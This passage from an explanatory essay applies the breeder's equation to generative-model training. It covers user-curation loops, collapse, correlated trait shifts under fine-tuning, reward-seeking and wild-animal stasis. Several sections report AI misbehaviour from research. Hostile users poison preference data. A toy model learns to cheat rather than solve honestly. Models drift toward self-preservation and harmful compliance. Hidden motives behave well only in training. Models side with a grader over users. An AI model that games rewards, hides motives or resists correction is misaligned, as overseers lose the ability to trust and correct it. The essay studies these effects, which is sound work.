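The proof assumes that users' preferences never change, that the model can represent any distribution, and that training fits the picked outputs perfectly. It also assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the original model sometimes comes close to it. Without that limit, the spread of rewards may not shrink. If rewards followed a normal curve, for example, multiplying each output's probability by e^r would raise the average reward by σ² every round and leave the spread unchanged. Under the proof's assumptions, the loop ends with the best outputs the original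 model could already produce, in their original proportions, so outputs that tie for the highest reward can remain varied.

In an experiment with small pictures of ten kinds of object, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures per round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, almost all the pictures the model generated were of aeroplanes.

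Mixing in real data at every round changes the outcome. Suppose half of each training set is real examples, half of them good, and the other half is outputs that users picked. The share of good outputs in the earlier example then settles at 68 per cent, where the effect of the real data balances that of the users' preferences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its starting value in such a loop. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, which is a quarter when users choose among four. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

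### Careless and hostile users

Users don't all want the same thing, and some may want to spoil the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a share φ of hostile users, whose preferences follow a different reward, q. When K is large, their result implies that the average of e^r changes in one round by

(1 − φ) × Var(e^r)/E(e^r) + φ × Cov(e^r, e^q)/E(e^q)

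Users who pick at random make the covariance zero, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. Hostile users make the covariance negative, so the model is no longer certain to reach the maximum.

The harm hostile users do depends on their share of all users. In the example of good and poor outputs, suppose hostile users like the poor outputs as strongly as other users like the good ones. If they make up 20 per cent of users, good outputs still replace the poor ones, but more slowly. If they make up 40 per cent, the share of good outputs settles at 70 per cent. Poor outputs never disappear if hostile users make up more than 25 per cent.

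A planned attack can do more damage by changing fewer preferences. Wei and Zhang used the same ten kinds of picture and ranked them in a fixed order of preference, with aeroplanes first. They then changed the 20 per cent of recorded preferences that would mislead training most. The average reward fell round after round, and the model came to draw mostly the kinds that users liked least. Changing a random 20 per cent gave erratic results that differed widely between runs. Adding real pictures brought the model's output closer to the real mixture but did not bring back the users' favourites. This is to be expected, because real data pull the model towards their own average whatever users want.

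### When the selected score itself falls

When no spread is left, S is zero and the breeder's equation predicts that the average will not change. In some reinforcement learning, however, the average falls sharply. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes small language models trained on mathematics and other problems whose answers a program can check. Accuracy first rose and then dropped abruptly with five common training methods.

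Their explanation is that training destroys variety the model still needs. They group attempts at a problem into strategies, so that a training step affects all attempts in a strategy in nearly the same way. In practice, these groups matched recognisable methods of solution. They prove that, for small training steps and long answers, training very probably concentrates on a single strategy for as long as accuracy holds up. They prove in a second theorem that good accuracy on problems with varied answers requires several strategies, so concentrating on one eventually conflicts with staying accurate. A multiple-choice science test with four options per question was an exception, because it has too few possible answers for the second theorem to apply.

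A common safeguard is a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. Huang and colleagues show that this penalty cannot prevent the model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's advantage in reward is large enough compared with the penalty. Their remedy is to show the model four solution methods per problem and hold back any strategy that grows faster than the others. It raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, to 56.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best alternative.

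Adding the four methods to the prompts without the balancing step helped little or not at all, so the balancing seems to matter. The experiment supports the remedy better than the exact theory, because the estimate of how many strategies a problem has came from another language model's lists. It still shows that a forecast based on the selected score alone can miss a collapse.

### Losing outputs by chance

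Random drift, usually described with the Wright–Fisher model, also shrinks the spread, even without selection. If a model produces N outputs at random and its successor copies their distribution exactly, the expected variance falls from σ² to (1 − 1/N)σ². The lost σ²/N is the variance of the random change in the average. Across repeated runs, the averages spread out, while the outputs within each run become more alike.

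Gilestro applies the same rule to diversity, defined as the chance that two randomly drawn outputs differ. With N outputs per round, the expected diversity after t rounds is (1 − 1/N)^t times the original. Over ten rounds, it falls by 1 per cent with 1,000 outputs per round and by 40 per cent with 20. Keeping the top half removes 64 per cent of the variance in a single round, so random drift contributes little to the loss of spread in a large, strictly filtered loop. Drift matters more for rare outputs, which can vanish while the overall diversity hardly changes.

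In animals, which carry two copies of each gene, a population of N breeding individuals loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variance per generation, so the response to selection shrinks over time. For the infinitesimal model, Hill quotes a limit on the total response from the initial variation of up to 2N times the first generation's response, or 40 times for a herd with an effective size of 20. New mutations can add to this.

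Real networks can lose variety more slowly or faster than pure sampling predicts. Gilestro found that two kinds of sequence-generating network lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image-generating network lost it faster because it overproduced its most common outputs, and it went from thirty kinds of picture to one within fifteen rounds.

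*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) tested the drift prediction on simple language models that learn from three-word sequences. The first model trained on *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, and each later model trained on text from the one before it. Because the prediction has no adjustable quantities, this test is stricter than fitting a curve to the results. The paper concludes that these models lose rare words through sampling and that fresh text replaces them, much as migrants bring lost genes back into a population.

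### Does keeping earlier data help?

The best-known account of such losses is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that rare content disappears first and that later models drift towards their own most common output, a process known as model collapse. But Gilestro notes that, in the same study, retaining 10 per cent of the original data left only minor damage.

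Later work has mostly examined which data a developer should keep. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that enough real data keeps training stable. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* finds that keeping every past collection of text avoids collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also reports that accumulating data can have very different results from replacing it, but says accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. Whether accumulation prevents collapse is still disputed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which the error levels off when data accumulate and another which argues that accumulation only delays collapse.

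A short calculation suggests how both could be right. Riis shows that if new text replaces a fraction α of a collection, that round adds random variance proportional to α². When every round adds an equal batch and nothing is thrown away, α is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4. The squares of these fractions approach a total of about 0.64 as the rounds continue. Random drift over all rounds therefore adds less variance than a single round of full replacement would.

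Directional change, unlike random drift, adds up in proportion to α itself, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. Suppose each new batch averages 1 point above the data that its model learned from. With full replacement, the average rises by 10 points in 10 rounds and 100 points in 100 rounds. With accumulation, it rises by 2.0 points in 10 rounds and 4.2 points in 100. Keeping old data therefore almost stops random drift but only slows directional change, whether that change comes from a filter or from a network's own bias.

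Fresh real data in every round can stop both. How much a developer needs depends on what they want to preserve. In Gilestro's sampling model, diversity depends on the number of real examples and hardly at all on their share of the training set. If each round combines m real examples with a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in the real data. One real example per round preserves two-thirds of it, and ten preserve 95 per cent.

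Rare items need far more real examples. A round needs about 10,000 to have even a 63 per cent chance of including an item that occurs once in 10,000 examples. When Gilestro used the whole budget on one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 per cent when the same budget covered all ten.

Trained networks usually need more real data than this because they add errors. Gilestro's image network needed about 10 per cent real data to keep all thirty kinds of picture, twice the share that the sampling model needed to preserve most of its diversity. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), 10 per cent was too little to stop errors from accumulating from round to round in models of the type used to generate images. Their outputs became more spread out, which neither selection nor random drift would be expected to cause.

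## What happens to traits the filter does not score?

Selection usually changes more than the trait it acts on. Breeders who choose lean pigs may find that the next generation also grows more slowly. Biologists predict such correlated responses with a version of the breeder's equation that includes several traits at once. The same equation can also explain why a trait sometimes stays the same when breeders select against it.

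### The breeder's equation for several traits

Russell Lande published the extended equation in 1979:

R = Gβ

R is now a list of changes, one for each trait's average. β lists the selection gradients. Each gradient is the effect on relative fitness of one more unit of a trait while the other traits stay the same, so it measures direct selection only. G is a table of additive genetic variances and covariances. The covariance between two traits is positive if genes that raise one tend to raise the other. For two traits, the equation becomes

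R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In an invented herd of pigs, genes for fast growth also tend to make the animals fatter. The genetic variance is 1,600 (g/day)² for daily growth and 4 mm² for back fat, and the covariance between them is 40. One breeder selects only against fat, while another selects against fat equally strongly but also favours growth.

| | β for growth | β for fat | Change in growth | Change in fat |
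|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects against fat only | 0 | −0.1 | 40 × (−0.1) = −4 g/day | 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 mm |
| Also selects for growth | +0.01 | −0.1 | 1,600 × 0.01 + 40 × (−0.1) = +12 g/day | 40 × 0.01 + 4 × (−0.1) = 0 mm |

The first breeder's pigs grow more slowly even though the breeder does not select against growth. The second breeder's pigs stay as fat as before because selection for growth raises fat by exactly as much as selection against fat lowers it.

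The single-trait equation could have wrongly led the second breeder to expect leaner pigs. Suppose the total variance of fat, including environmental effects, is 10, and the total covariance between fat and growth is 50. The selection differential for fat is then 10 × (−0.1) + 50 × 0.01 = −0.5 mm, so the chosen parents are leaner than the herd average. With a heritability of 4/10 = 0.4, the equation predicts that fat will fall by 0.2 mm. The fall does not occur because the genes for fat also affect reproduction through growth, which the equation assumes they don't.

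### What would correspond to G in a model?

If a trait is visible in the kept answers, a developer may not need G to predict how it will change. If the model fits its kept set perfectly, R = S holds for unscored traits too, so measuring the trait in the pool and in the kept set is enough.

The difficult traits are those that cannot be observed in the kept answers. Answers about sorting algorithms, for example, contain little spite or power-seeking. Training on these answers could still change how the model behaves in other situations, because the same parameters produce all its behaviour.

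Reinforcement learning has a theoretical counterpart to G. A small training step changes a trait by η(∇T · ∇J), the step size times the dot product of the trait's and the reward's gradients. If the reward measures trait A, the step changes trait B by η(∇T_B · ∇T_A). Rewarding B would change A by the same amount, because the order of the gradients doesn't affect their dot product. A table of these products for all pairs of traits would therefore be symmetric, as G is.

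Huang and colleagues, who studied how reinforcement learning collapses onto a single strategy, derive an equation that contains a finer-grained version of this table, called a kernel. The kernel describes how rewarding one answer changes the probability of another, even when the two answers are to different prompts. It can change from one training step to the next, so the links between traits need not stay constant.

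Ordinary fine-tuning gives less reason to expect symmetry. It makes particular example answers more likely, and those answers have many features besides the intended trait, so training on cooperative examples might reduce spite much more than training on spiteful examples reduces cooperation.

### Twenty-four tendencies in three models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured such a table for 24 traits, including agreeableness, appetite for risk, power-seeking and claims to be sentient. They used Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (before its training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time and then measured all 24, using four methods:

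- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, with the trait's score as the reward

Another language model scored the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers replaced questions whose reference answers also differed on several other traits, to keep the traits separate. They increased all 24 traits but decreased only seven, and they used only fine-tuning for the decreases. They ran each combination once and excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait had hardly changed.

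The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, but some individual effects were large. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and fine-tuning a model to sound certain lowered agreeableness by 2.2. Agreeableness fell although nobody had selected against it, as growth did in the first breeder's pigs.

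Much of the change in each trait did not depend on which trait was targeted. For each trait, Hunter and colleagues averaged the changes over all the runs that targeted something else. They call this average "drift", though unlike random drift it has a consistent direction. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across traits, the drift was towards the base model (rank correlation 0.88), so almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the training that made the base model an assistant.

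In the breeder's equation, this shared shift is a transmission bias, which a forecast has to add to Gβ. The natural control is to fine-tune on answers meant to show no particular trait. When Hunter and colleagues did this, the two traits moved in the same directions but only by 0.15 and −0.34, so the neutral control accounted for only part of the shift.

Traits can also depend on which model wrote the training examples. In an experiment with an older Llama model, neutral fine-tuning moved its traits towards those of the model that had written the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for one source model and 0.71 for another, but no better than chance for a third. Such transfer could help explain why some traits remained after filtering in Engels and Nanda's work.

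### Could anyone predict the side effects?

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. They judged each by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the measured changes, which is 1 if the two are in the same order and about 0 if the forecasts are no better than guessing.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
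| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average shift in the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction (B on A, to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

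Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, the test questions and the scoring rules, but not the results. In each condition, Hunter and colleagues gave it a different theory of generalisation to apply, or no theory. It did not do clearly better with any theory than with none, and with every theory it did worse than a baseline that assumed every fine-tuning run has the same side effects.

Correlations between human personality traits partly predicted how fine-tuning for one trait changed others. Honest and humble people tend to be less narcissistic, and fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59. But fine-tuning for narcissism hardly changed honesty and humility (−0.08). Cooperation training lowered agreeableness and care for the user, contrary to the human pattern.

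Measurements on models therefore predicted side effects better than the forecast based on human personality did. A developer could estimate the side effects of fine-tuning a large model by first training a smaller one on the same examples, or by asking the large model for the trait in a system prompt, though neither method gives a precise forecast. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes. Where the human personality forecast predicted a sizeable effect, the typical change was only 63 per cent as large as predicted.

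### Are the side effects symmetric?

Because G is symmetric, one unit of direct selection on fat changes growth by as much as one unit of direct selection on growth changes fat. Hunter and colleagues tested whether they could predict how training for trait A changes trait B from how training for B changes A. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.56 for GRPO but only 0.18 for fine-tuning.

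The theory of small training steps would predict this difference, because GRPO follows the slope of the trait's own score, while fine-tuning follows the details of 50 examples. However, this explanation was offered after the results were known, and the GRPO runs took up to 15 steps, over which the slopes can change.

The low figure for fine-tuning does not rule out a symmetric table, because the test used the raw changes, which include the shared shift. Suppose two traits have no link, but any fine-tuning raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 1.0. Training for the first will appear to lower the second, and training for the second will appear to raise the first. Subtracting the shared shift from every run would remove this false asymmetry, much as breeders subtract the change in a control group.

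Raw side effects also differ when selection pressure is unequal. The pigs' G is symmetric, yet selection on fat alone changes growth by 10 grams per day for every millimetre of fat, while selection on growth alone changes fat by one millimetre for every 40 grams per day of growth. The two effects match only after each trait is divided by its genetic standard deviation (40 grams per day for growth and 2 mm for fat). Selection that changes either trait by one standard deviation then changes the other by half a standard deviation. Hunter and colleagues put all traits on a common scale, but their forecast did not adjust for how far each target had moved.

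Measurements inside an earlier model give another reason for doubt. Hunter and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the model's internal activity. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly the same way, whereas in a G-like system, training for opposite traits should push in roughly opposite directions. Even after the researchers removed the part common to all the shifts, the shifts for traits expected to be opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

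### Are the side effects stable?

A forecast over many rounds needs G to stay roughly constant, and even in animals it may not. Zhang (2026), in *Tolerance measured at one developmental stage mispredicts climate resilience in an animal*, raised families of clams in ordinary seawater and in water as acidic as the oceans may become by the end of the century. In the acidic water, families whose larvae coped well tended to cope badly after metamorphosis (a correlation of −0.53), but the same families showed no such link in ordinary seawater. Measuring G only in ordinary seawater would therefore not reveal that selecting the toughest larvae could produce weaker adults in acidic water.

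The links between a model's traits also depend on the training method. The side effects of fine-tuning in one model resembled those in the others (0.71) much more than they resembled the side effects of GRPO in the same model (0.42). It may therefore be better to think of each training method as having its own table of trait links, which carries over fairly well between models.

Some traits also shift together across methods. After subtracting each method's average shift, Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that together accounted for about half of the variance, and the same groups appeared in all three models. The first group contains narcissism, power-seeking, appetite for risk and claims of superintelligence. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user move in the opposite direction to punitiveness. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

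The links between traits can also change during a single run. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies student models that pick up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated training data, much as models trained on number sequences picked up a preference for owls. Early in training, the students shifted in broadly similar ways whatever the teacher's trait, and more specific differences appeared later. When the teacher preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, a related shade could eventually replace the teacher's in the student's preferences. A table of the links measured after a few steps would not have predicted this replacement.

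A population can still reach an optimum while G changes. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, cites an earlier proof that changes in G can slow the approach to a fitness peak but cannot make the peak unstable if evolution is continuous. With separate generations, the population's average can jump past the peak. In Ridenhour's simplest case, each generation multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − pa, where p is the genetic variance and a measures how sharply fitness falls away from the peak. If pa is 0.5, the distance halves. If pa is 1.7, a population that starts 10 units above the optimum lands 7 units below it and then rises again. If pa is above 2, the population moves further away each time. A trait can therefore change direction repeatedly even though selection always favours the same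 value.

### When the reward ignores a trait

An unscored trait can also become more common because it tends to occur in answers that score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this idea to patterns of reasoning. A pattern spreads to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select that pattern, but its likelihood beforehand also matters.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the two parts into a formula, borrowing from population genetics. With GRPO, each batch of training changes a behaviour's log-weight, which determines its probability relative to other behaviours, by

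Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and Ā is their average advantage, which is how many standard deviations their reward is above the average for the same prompt. The constant κη depends on how the developers train the model. If answers that begin with a plan have an average advantage of 0.3 and make up 10 per cent of all answers, Δθ is 0.03κη. If they make up 1 per cent, Δθ is 0.003κη.

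Beam's developers found that this combination predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately than the behaviours' initial frequencies alone. They also used it to forecast gains in reward before training began, with a constant fitted to a single run. According to the same formula, reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation within each group of answers, so it stops rising when the answers within each group all get the same score.

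The formula has an odd consequence for traits that make no difference to the reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a toy model in which two methods of solving a task succeed equally well and everything else fails. Suppose the model uses method A in 30 per cent of its answers and method B in 20 per cent, and fails in the other half. If success earns 1 and failure 0, both methods have an advantage of 0.5. (Geodesic's version does not divide by the standard deviation.) But the log-weight of A rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per unit of step size and that of B by only 0.10, because the model tries A more often. With many small steps, A's share of the successful answers grows as follows:

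| Answers that succeed | Successful answers that use A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |

These figures are worked out for this example. Geodesic proves that, in general, the more common of two equally rewarded methods keeps becoming more common relative to the other. If a developer instead kept the successful answers and trained the model to imitate them perfectly, A would stay at 60 per cent of successes on average. So an unscored trait can decline under reinforcement learning even when filtering with the same selection would leave it unchanged.

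Chance can decide the outcome when the two methods start out equally common. In Geodesic's simulations, whichever method the model happened to sample more often in the first steps tended to become more common, so runs with identical starting points produced different final models. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences. A single run may therefore be weak evidence of whether the reward favours a trait.

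Geodesic also simulated a model that could either solve tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If the model rarely cheated at the start, it first learned to solve the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it always switched to cheating. A forecast based on the early rounds would have shown honesty rising.

Some differences do not show in the training answers. Geodesic's last toy model has one motive that leads to good answers everywhere and another that leads to equally good answers in training but bad ones elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives were indistinguishable during training, so no selection differential measured on the training answers could have separated them. They still behaved differently in new situations. Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

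### Does varied training favour general strategies?

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses another toy model, studies when reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. Each answer uses either such reasoning or task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with use and can eventually earn full reward, so the result depends on which one gets ahead.

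In a single training environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts out more successful or because its success improves faster. With several environments, the outcome also depends on how much practice in one environment helps in the others. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, adding environments favours it. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to win.

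A simplified calculation, which is not from the post, shows why. If a fixed amount of training is spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets a tenth of the practice. In each environment, a general strategy gets the same tenth directly, plus another 9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 if practice in the other nine counts half as much. Its total of 0.55 is 5.5 times the trick's effective practice. With only one environment, the two would get the same amount.

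*Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not make reward-seeking more effective at that task, and that every answer falls cleanly into one of two classes.

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, leads to a similar prediction. More varied training with the same amount of computing should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

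Like the Price equation, the framework breaks down the causes of a change in how common a trait is. But the Price equation puts everything other than selection into one transmission term, while Apollo Research wants to identify particular training pressures so that developers can act on them. Apollo Research tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The Price equation is a mathematical identity and would need no such test, so the framework presumably makes assumptions about training that could have proved wrong.

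Evidence that reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward is mixed. In an earlier experiment, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of a model that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

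The failed replication does not refute the prediction about variety, because neither experiment varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward some of the time, then train copies of it on different numbers of environments. If the theory is right, copies that train on more environments should need a weaker starting tendency to become reward-seekers.

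## Why have predicted changes failed to appear in wild animals?

The breeder's equation usually predicts change fairly accurately in breeding programmes and laboratory experiments, but it often fails in wild populations. Even when a trait is heritable and animals with more of it leave more offspring, the population's average can stay the same or fall. Biologists call this the paradox of stasis.

In *Explaining stasis*, Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk (2001) noted that biologists had rarely observed evolution directly in a natural population. This is odd because populations of one species usually differ genetically by more than random drift would explain, and field experiments have shown that rapid evolution is possible. Body weight is one example. According to *Bigger Is Fitter* (2017), its heritability averages 0.33 over 151 estimates, and selection nearly always favours heavier animals. If the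 parents in each generation were a fifth of a standard deviation heavier than average, weight should rise by 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.07 standard deviations per generation. A species with one generation a year would then gain more than six standard deviations in a century, but biologists do not see wild animals getting heavier at anything like that rate.

### Antlers of red deer

*Antler Size in Red Deer* (Kruuk, Slate and colleagues, 2002) used nearly 30 years of records from the Scottish island of Rum. Stags with larger antlers fathered more young over their lifetimes, even after the researchers corrected for body size. The selection gradient was 0.44 (standard error 0.18), meaning that antlers one standard deviation larger went with about 44 per cent more offspring than average. Antler mass was also heritable (heritability 0.33, standard error 0.12), but antlers did not become larger.

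Only males grow antlers, so selection acts only through fathers, which halves the predicted gain to roughly 0.33 × 0.44 / 2 = 0.07 standard deviations per generation. Thirty years is about four deer generations, so the expected total is about 0.3 standard deviations. A few bad years could hide a change that small, so the steady average is weak evidence that the equation failed.

Kruuk and colleagues found no evidence that stags with genes for large antlers had more offspring. They suggest that nutrition explains why stags with larger antlers nevertheless did. A well-fed stag grows larger antlers and also wins more fights for mates, but its sons do not inherit the food. The same problem arose in the earlier example of well-fed animals that were both heavier and more fertile. The deer results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since a direct test would have to vary the food supply.

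### Body weight of Soay sheep

The breeder's equation predicted that the Soay sheep of St Kilda would gain weight, but they became smaller. *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda* (Ozgul et al., 2009) reports on the females over about 20 years. Their average weight fell in every age group, by 80 to 170 grams a year. To find out why, Ozgul and colleagues used a version of the Price equation that treats each age group separately.

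| Cause of change in average weight | Grams per year |
|---|---|
| Growth of surviving sheep | +1,056 |
| Changes in the mix of ages, through births | +659 |
| Changes in the mix of ages, through survival | +251 |
| Better survival of heavier sheep | +153 |
| More lambs born to heavier sheep | +32 |
| Difference between lambs and their mothers | −2,220 |
| Link between litter size and that difference | −12 |
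| Total | −81 |

The largest figures mostly reflect the life cycle, in which new lambs lower the average weight and then raise it as they grow. Selection added 185 grams a year (153 + 32). But by their first August, daughters weighed about 150 grams less than their mothers had at the same age. That left at most 35 grams a year, or about 100 grams per generation, for a response to selection.

Ozgul and colleagues attribute the shortfall to young mothers, which are not yet fully grown and produce lambs smaller than they themselves were at birth. Ordinary regression towards the average would cause some shortfall anyway. If the heritability were 0.2, it would remove 0.8 × 185 = 148 grams, almost the whole amount. But only mothers under four years old had daughters lighter at birth than they had been, which supports the young-mother explanation because ordinary regression should affect older mothers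 too.

The young mothers explain why the sheep did not grow larger, but the sheep shrank because they put on less weight between their first and second August. This growth fell by an average of 93 grams a year over the study. Harsh winters had become less common, so small, slow-growing lambs that would once have died now survived. Their survival lowered the average growth rate and made the island more crowded, which slowed lambs' growth further. Selection still favoured heavy sheep throughout, but it explained only 5.8 per cent of the variation in weight change from year to year.

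### Condition of collared flycatchers

Researchers tracked the condition of young birds, meaning their relative body weight when they left the nest, in a population of collared flycatchers. The heritability of condition was about 0.30, and selection consistently favoured birds in better condition, but average condition declined over 20 years.

*Adaptation to a novel family environment* (2017) describes how Merilä and colleagues explained why the birds' condition had not improved as predicted. They estimated that genes for good condition had become more common, as expected under selection, but that warmer springs had reduced the supply of caterpillars, the nestlings' main food. Biologists call such hidden genetic change cryptic evolution.

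The deer and flycatcher explanations imply different effects of more food. If the caterpillars returned, the flycatchers should end up in better condition than before the decline. More food might also give the deer larger antlers, but no larger than the same food would have produced 30 years earlier, because their genes for antler size had not changed.

### Why the equation is risky with field data

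A field biologist can see that heavy animals left more young, but not why. This is why Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, as noted earlier, warned against applying the equation to such data.

The version of the breeder's equation for several traits helps only if researchers include every important cause of the association between a trait and reproductive success, whether that cause is another trait or a condition such as temperature or food. Adding leg length and horn length to an analysis of weight will not help if the missing cause is good grazing. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues argue that field researchers are unlikely ever to identify and measure all the causes, so estimates of selection will often be biased.

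A forecast can be wrong about the direction of change as well as the amount. *Bigger Is Fitter* describes wild rodents that evolved to be lighter even though heavier animals were more successful.

Averaging selection and heritability separately over harsh and mild years can also make the predicted change too large. Suppose that in harsh years parents are 4 units above average but the heritability is only 0.1, while in mild years there is no selection and the heritability is 0.5. The responses are 0.4 and zero, or 0.2 on average. Someone who multiplied the average selection differential of 2 by the average heritability of 0.3 would predict 0.6, three times the actual average response.

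### Telling genetic change from environmental change

One way to look for hidden evolution is to estimate each animal's breeding value and see whether the average changes from one birth year to the next. Researchers usually do this with the animal model, a statistical model that uses a family tree to divide a trait into genetic and environmental parts. If a heavy animal's half-siblings, cousins and offspring are also heavy, despite living in different years and places, the model attributes more of its weight to genes. A rising average breeding value alongside a falling average weight suggests that the environment has worsened.

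Biologists can also estimate Robertson's genetic covariance between the trait and fitness. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues used this idea to test the breeder's equation. They compared how strongly the number of offspring rises with the genetic part of a trait and with its lasting non-genetic part. The equation holds only if the two relationships are equally strong, as Robertson noted for dairy cows. If only the non-genetic part of a sheep's weight is associated with having more lambs, something else, such as food, probably increases both weight and the number of lambs.

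The test needs a lot of data. Of the 2,114 sheep with an estimate of lifetime breeding success, only 506 had any recorded lambs, so a small number of parents determine much of the result.

A trait can also change in the predicted direction without evolving. Biquet and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, studied when blue tits lay their eggs. Laying date was heritable and under selection, and the breeder's equation suggested that genetic change could explain much of the observed shift. But laying date had no genetic correlation with breeding success, so Robertson's covariance predicted no evolution, and the estimated breeding values showed no trend. The birds had adjusted their timing to conditions. Some researchers infer genetic change when an observed trend matches the equation's forecast, which would have been wrong for these blue tits. *Climate change,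 adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity* (2014) treats this approach with caution because selection and genetic variance are both hard to measure in nature.

The most direct method is to raise different generations under the same conditions. Suppose the plants in a meadow have become 5 cm shorter since 1990, and a botanist grows stored seed from 1990 beside fresh seed in one greenhouse. If the plants from fresh seed are 3 cm taller, the population has evolved to be taller while the meadow has become a worse place to grow. Because a mother's condition can affect her seeds, the botanist should first raise a generation of both kinds in the greenhouse and then compare their offspring.

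Researchers cannot raise past generations of long-lived animals alongside present ones. They can raise young from different present-day populations together, which shows whether those populations differ genetically but not whether either has changed. Studies of deer and sheep therefore depend on statistical methods to detect genetic change.

### How certain is an estimated breeding value?

Those methods were less reliable than many biologists had assumed. In *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*, Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues (2010) showed that the way researchers used best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), a standard technique for estimating breeding values, often gave biased results and made uncertain ones look more certain than they were.

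If an animal has few measured relatives, its estimated breeding value depends heavily on its own measurement, so the estimate can include the effects of a good summer as well as those of its genes. If many such animals come from the beginning or end of a study, the weather in those years can create a trend in estimated breeding values that looks like evolution.

Relatives' estimated breeding values also tend to share errors. If the model overestimates a ram's breeding value by 2 kg, it will tend to overestimate each of his lambs' breeding values by about 1 kg. A hundred of his lambs then look like independent evidence for a genetic gain, even though the same error affects all their estimates. Researchers who treated the estimates as exact measurements ignored these shared errors.

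Hadfield and colleagues recommended calculating the trend many times, each time with a different set of breeding values consistent with the data. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the trend is. They also recommended simulating how far breeding values would change through random drift alone, because a real genetic change may not be due to selection.

A 2007 analysis of Soay sheep found that adult weight fell by 100 to 200 grams a year between 1985 and 2005 while breeding values rose by 5 to 10 grams. When Hadfield and colleagues repeated the analysis with their method, the estimated rise was the same size but no longer statistically significant. The sheep might have evolved, but the data were also consistent with no evolution. The 2001 flycatcher result also relied on breeding values from an animal model, so it deserves similar caution.

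In *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022) studied the sheep again with ten more years of data and a different method. They used 1,168 sheep with recorded adult weights to estimate how much each of 35,882 genetic markers contributed to weight. They then added up these effects for another 5,627 sheep without adult weights. A good summer could not directly inflate the estimates for those sheep, because the estimates did not use their own weights.

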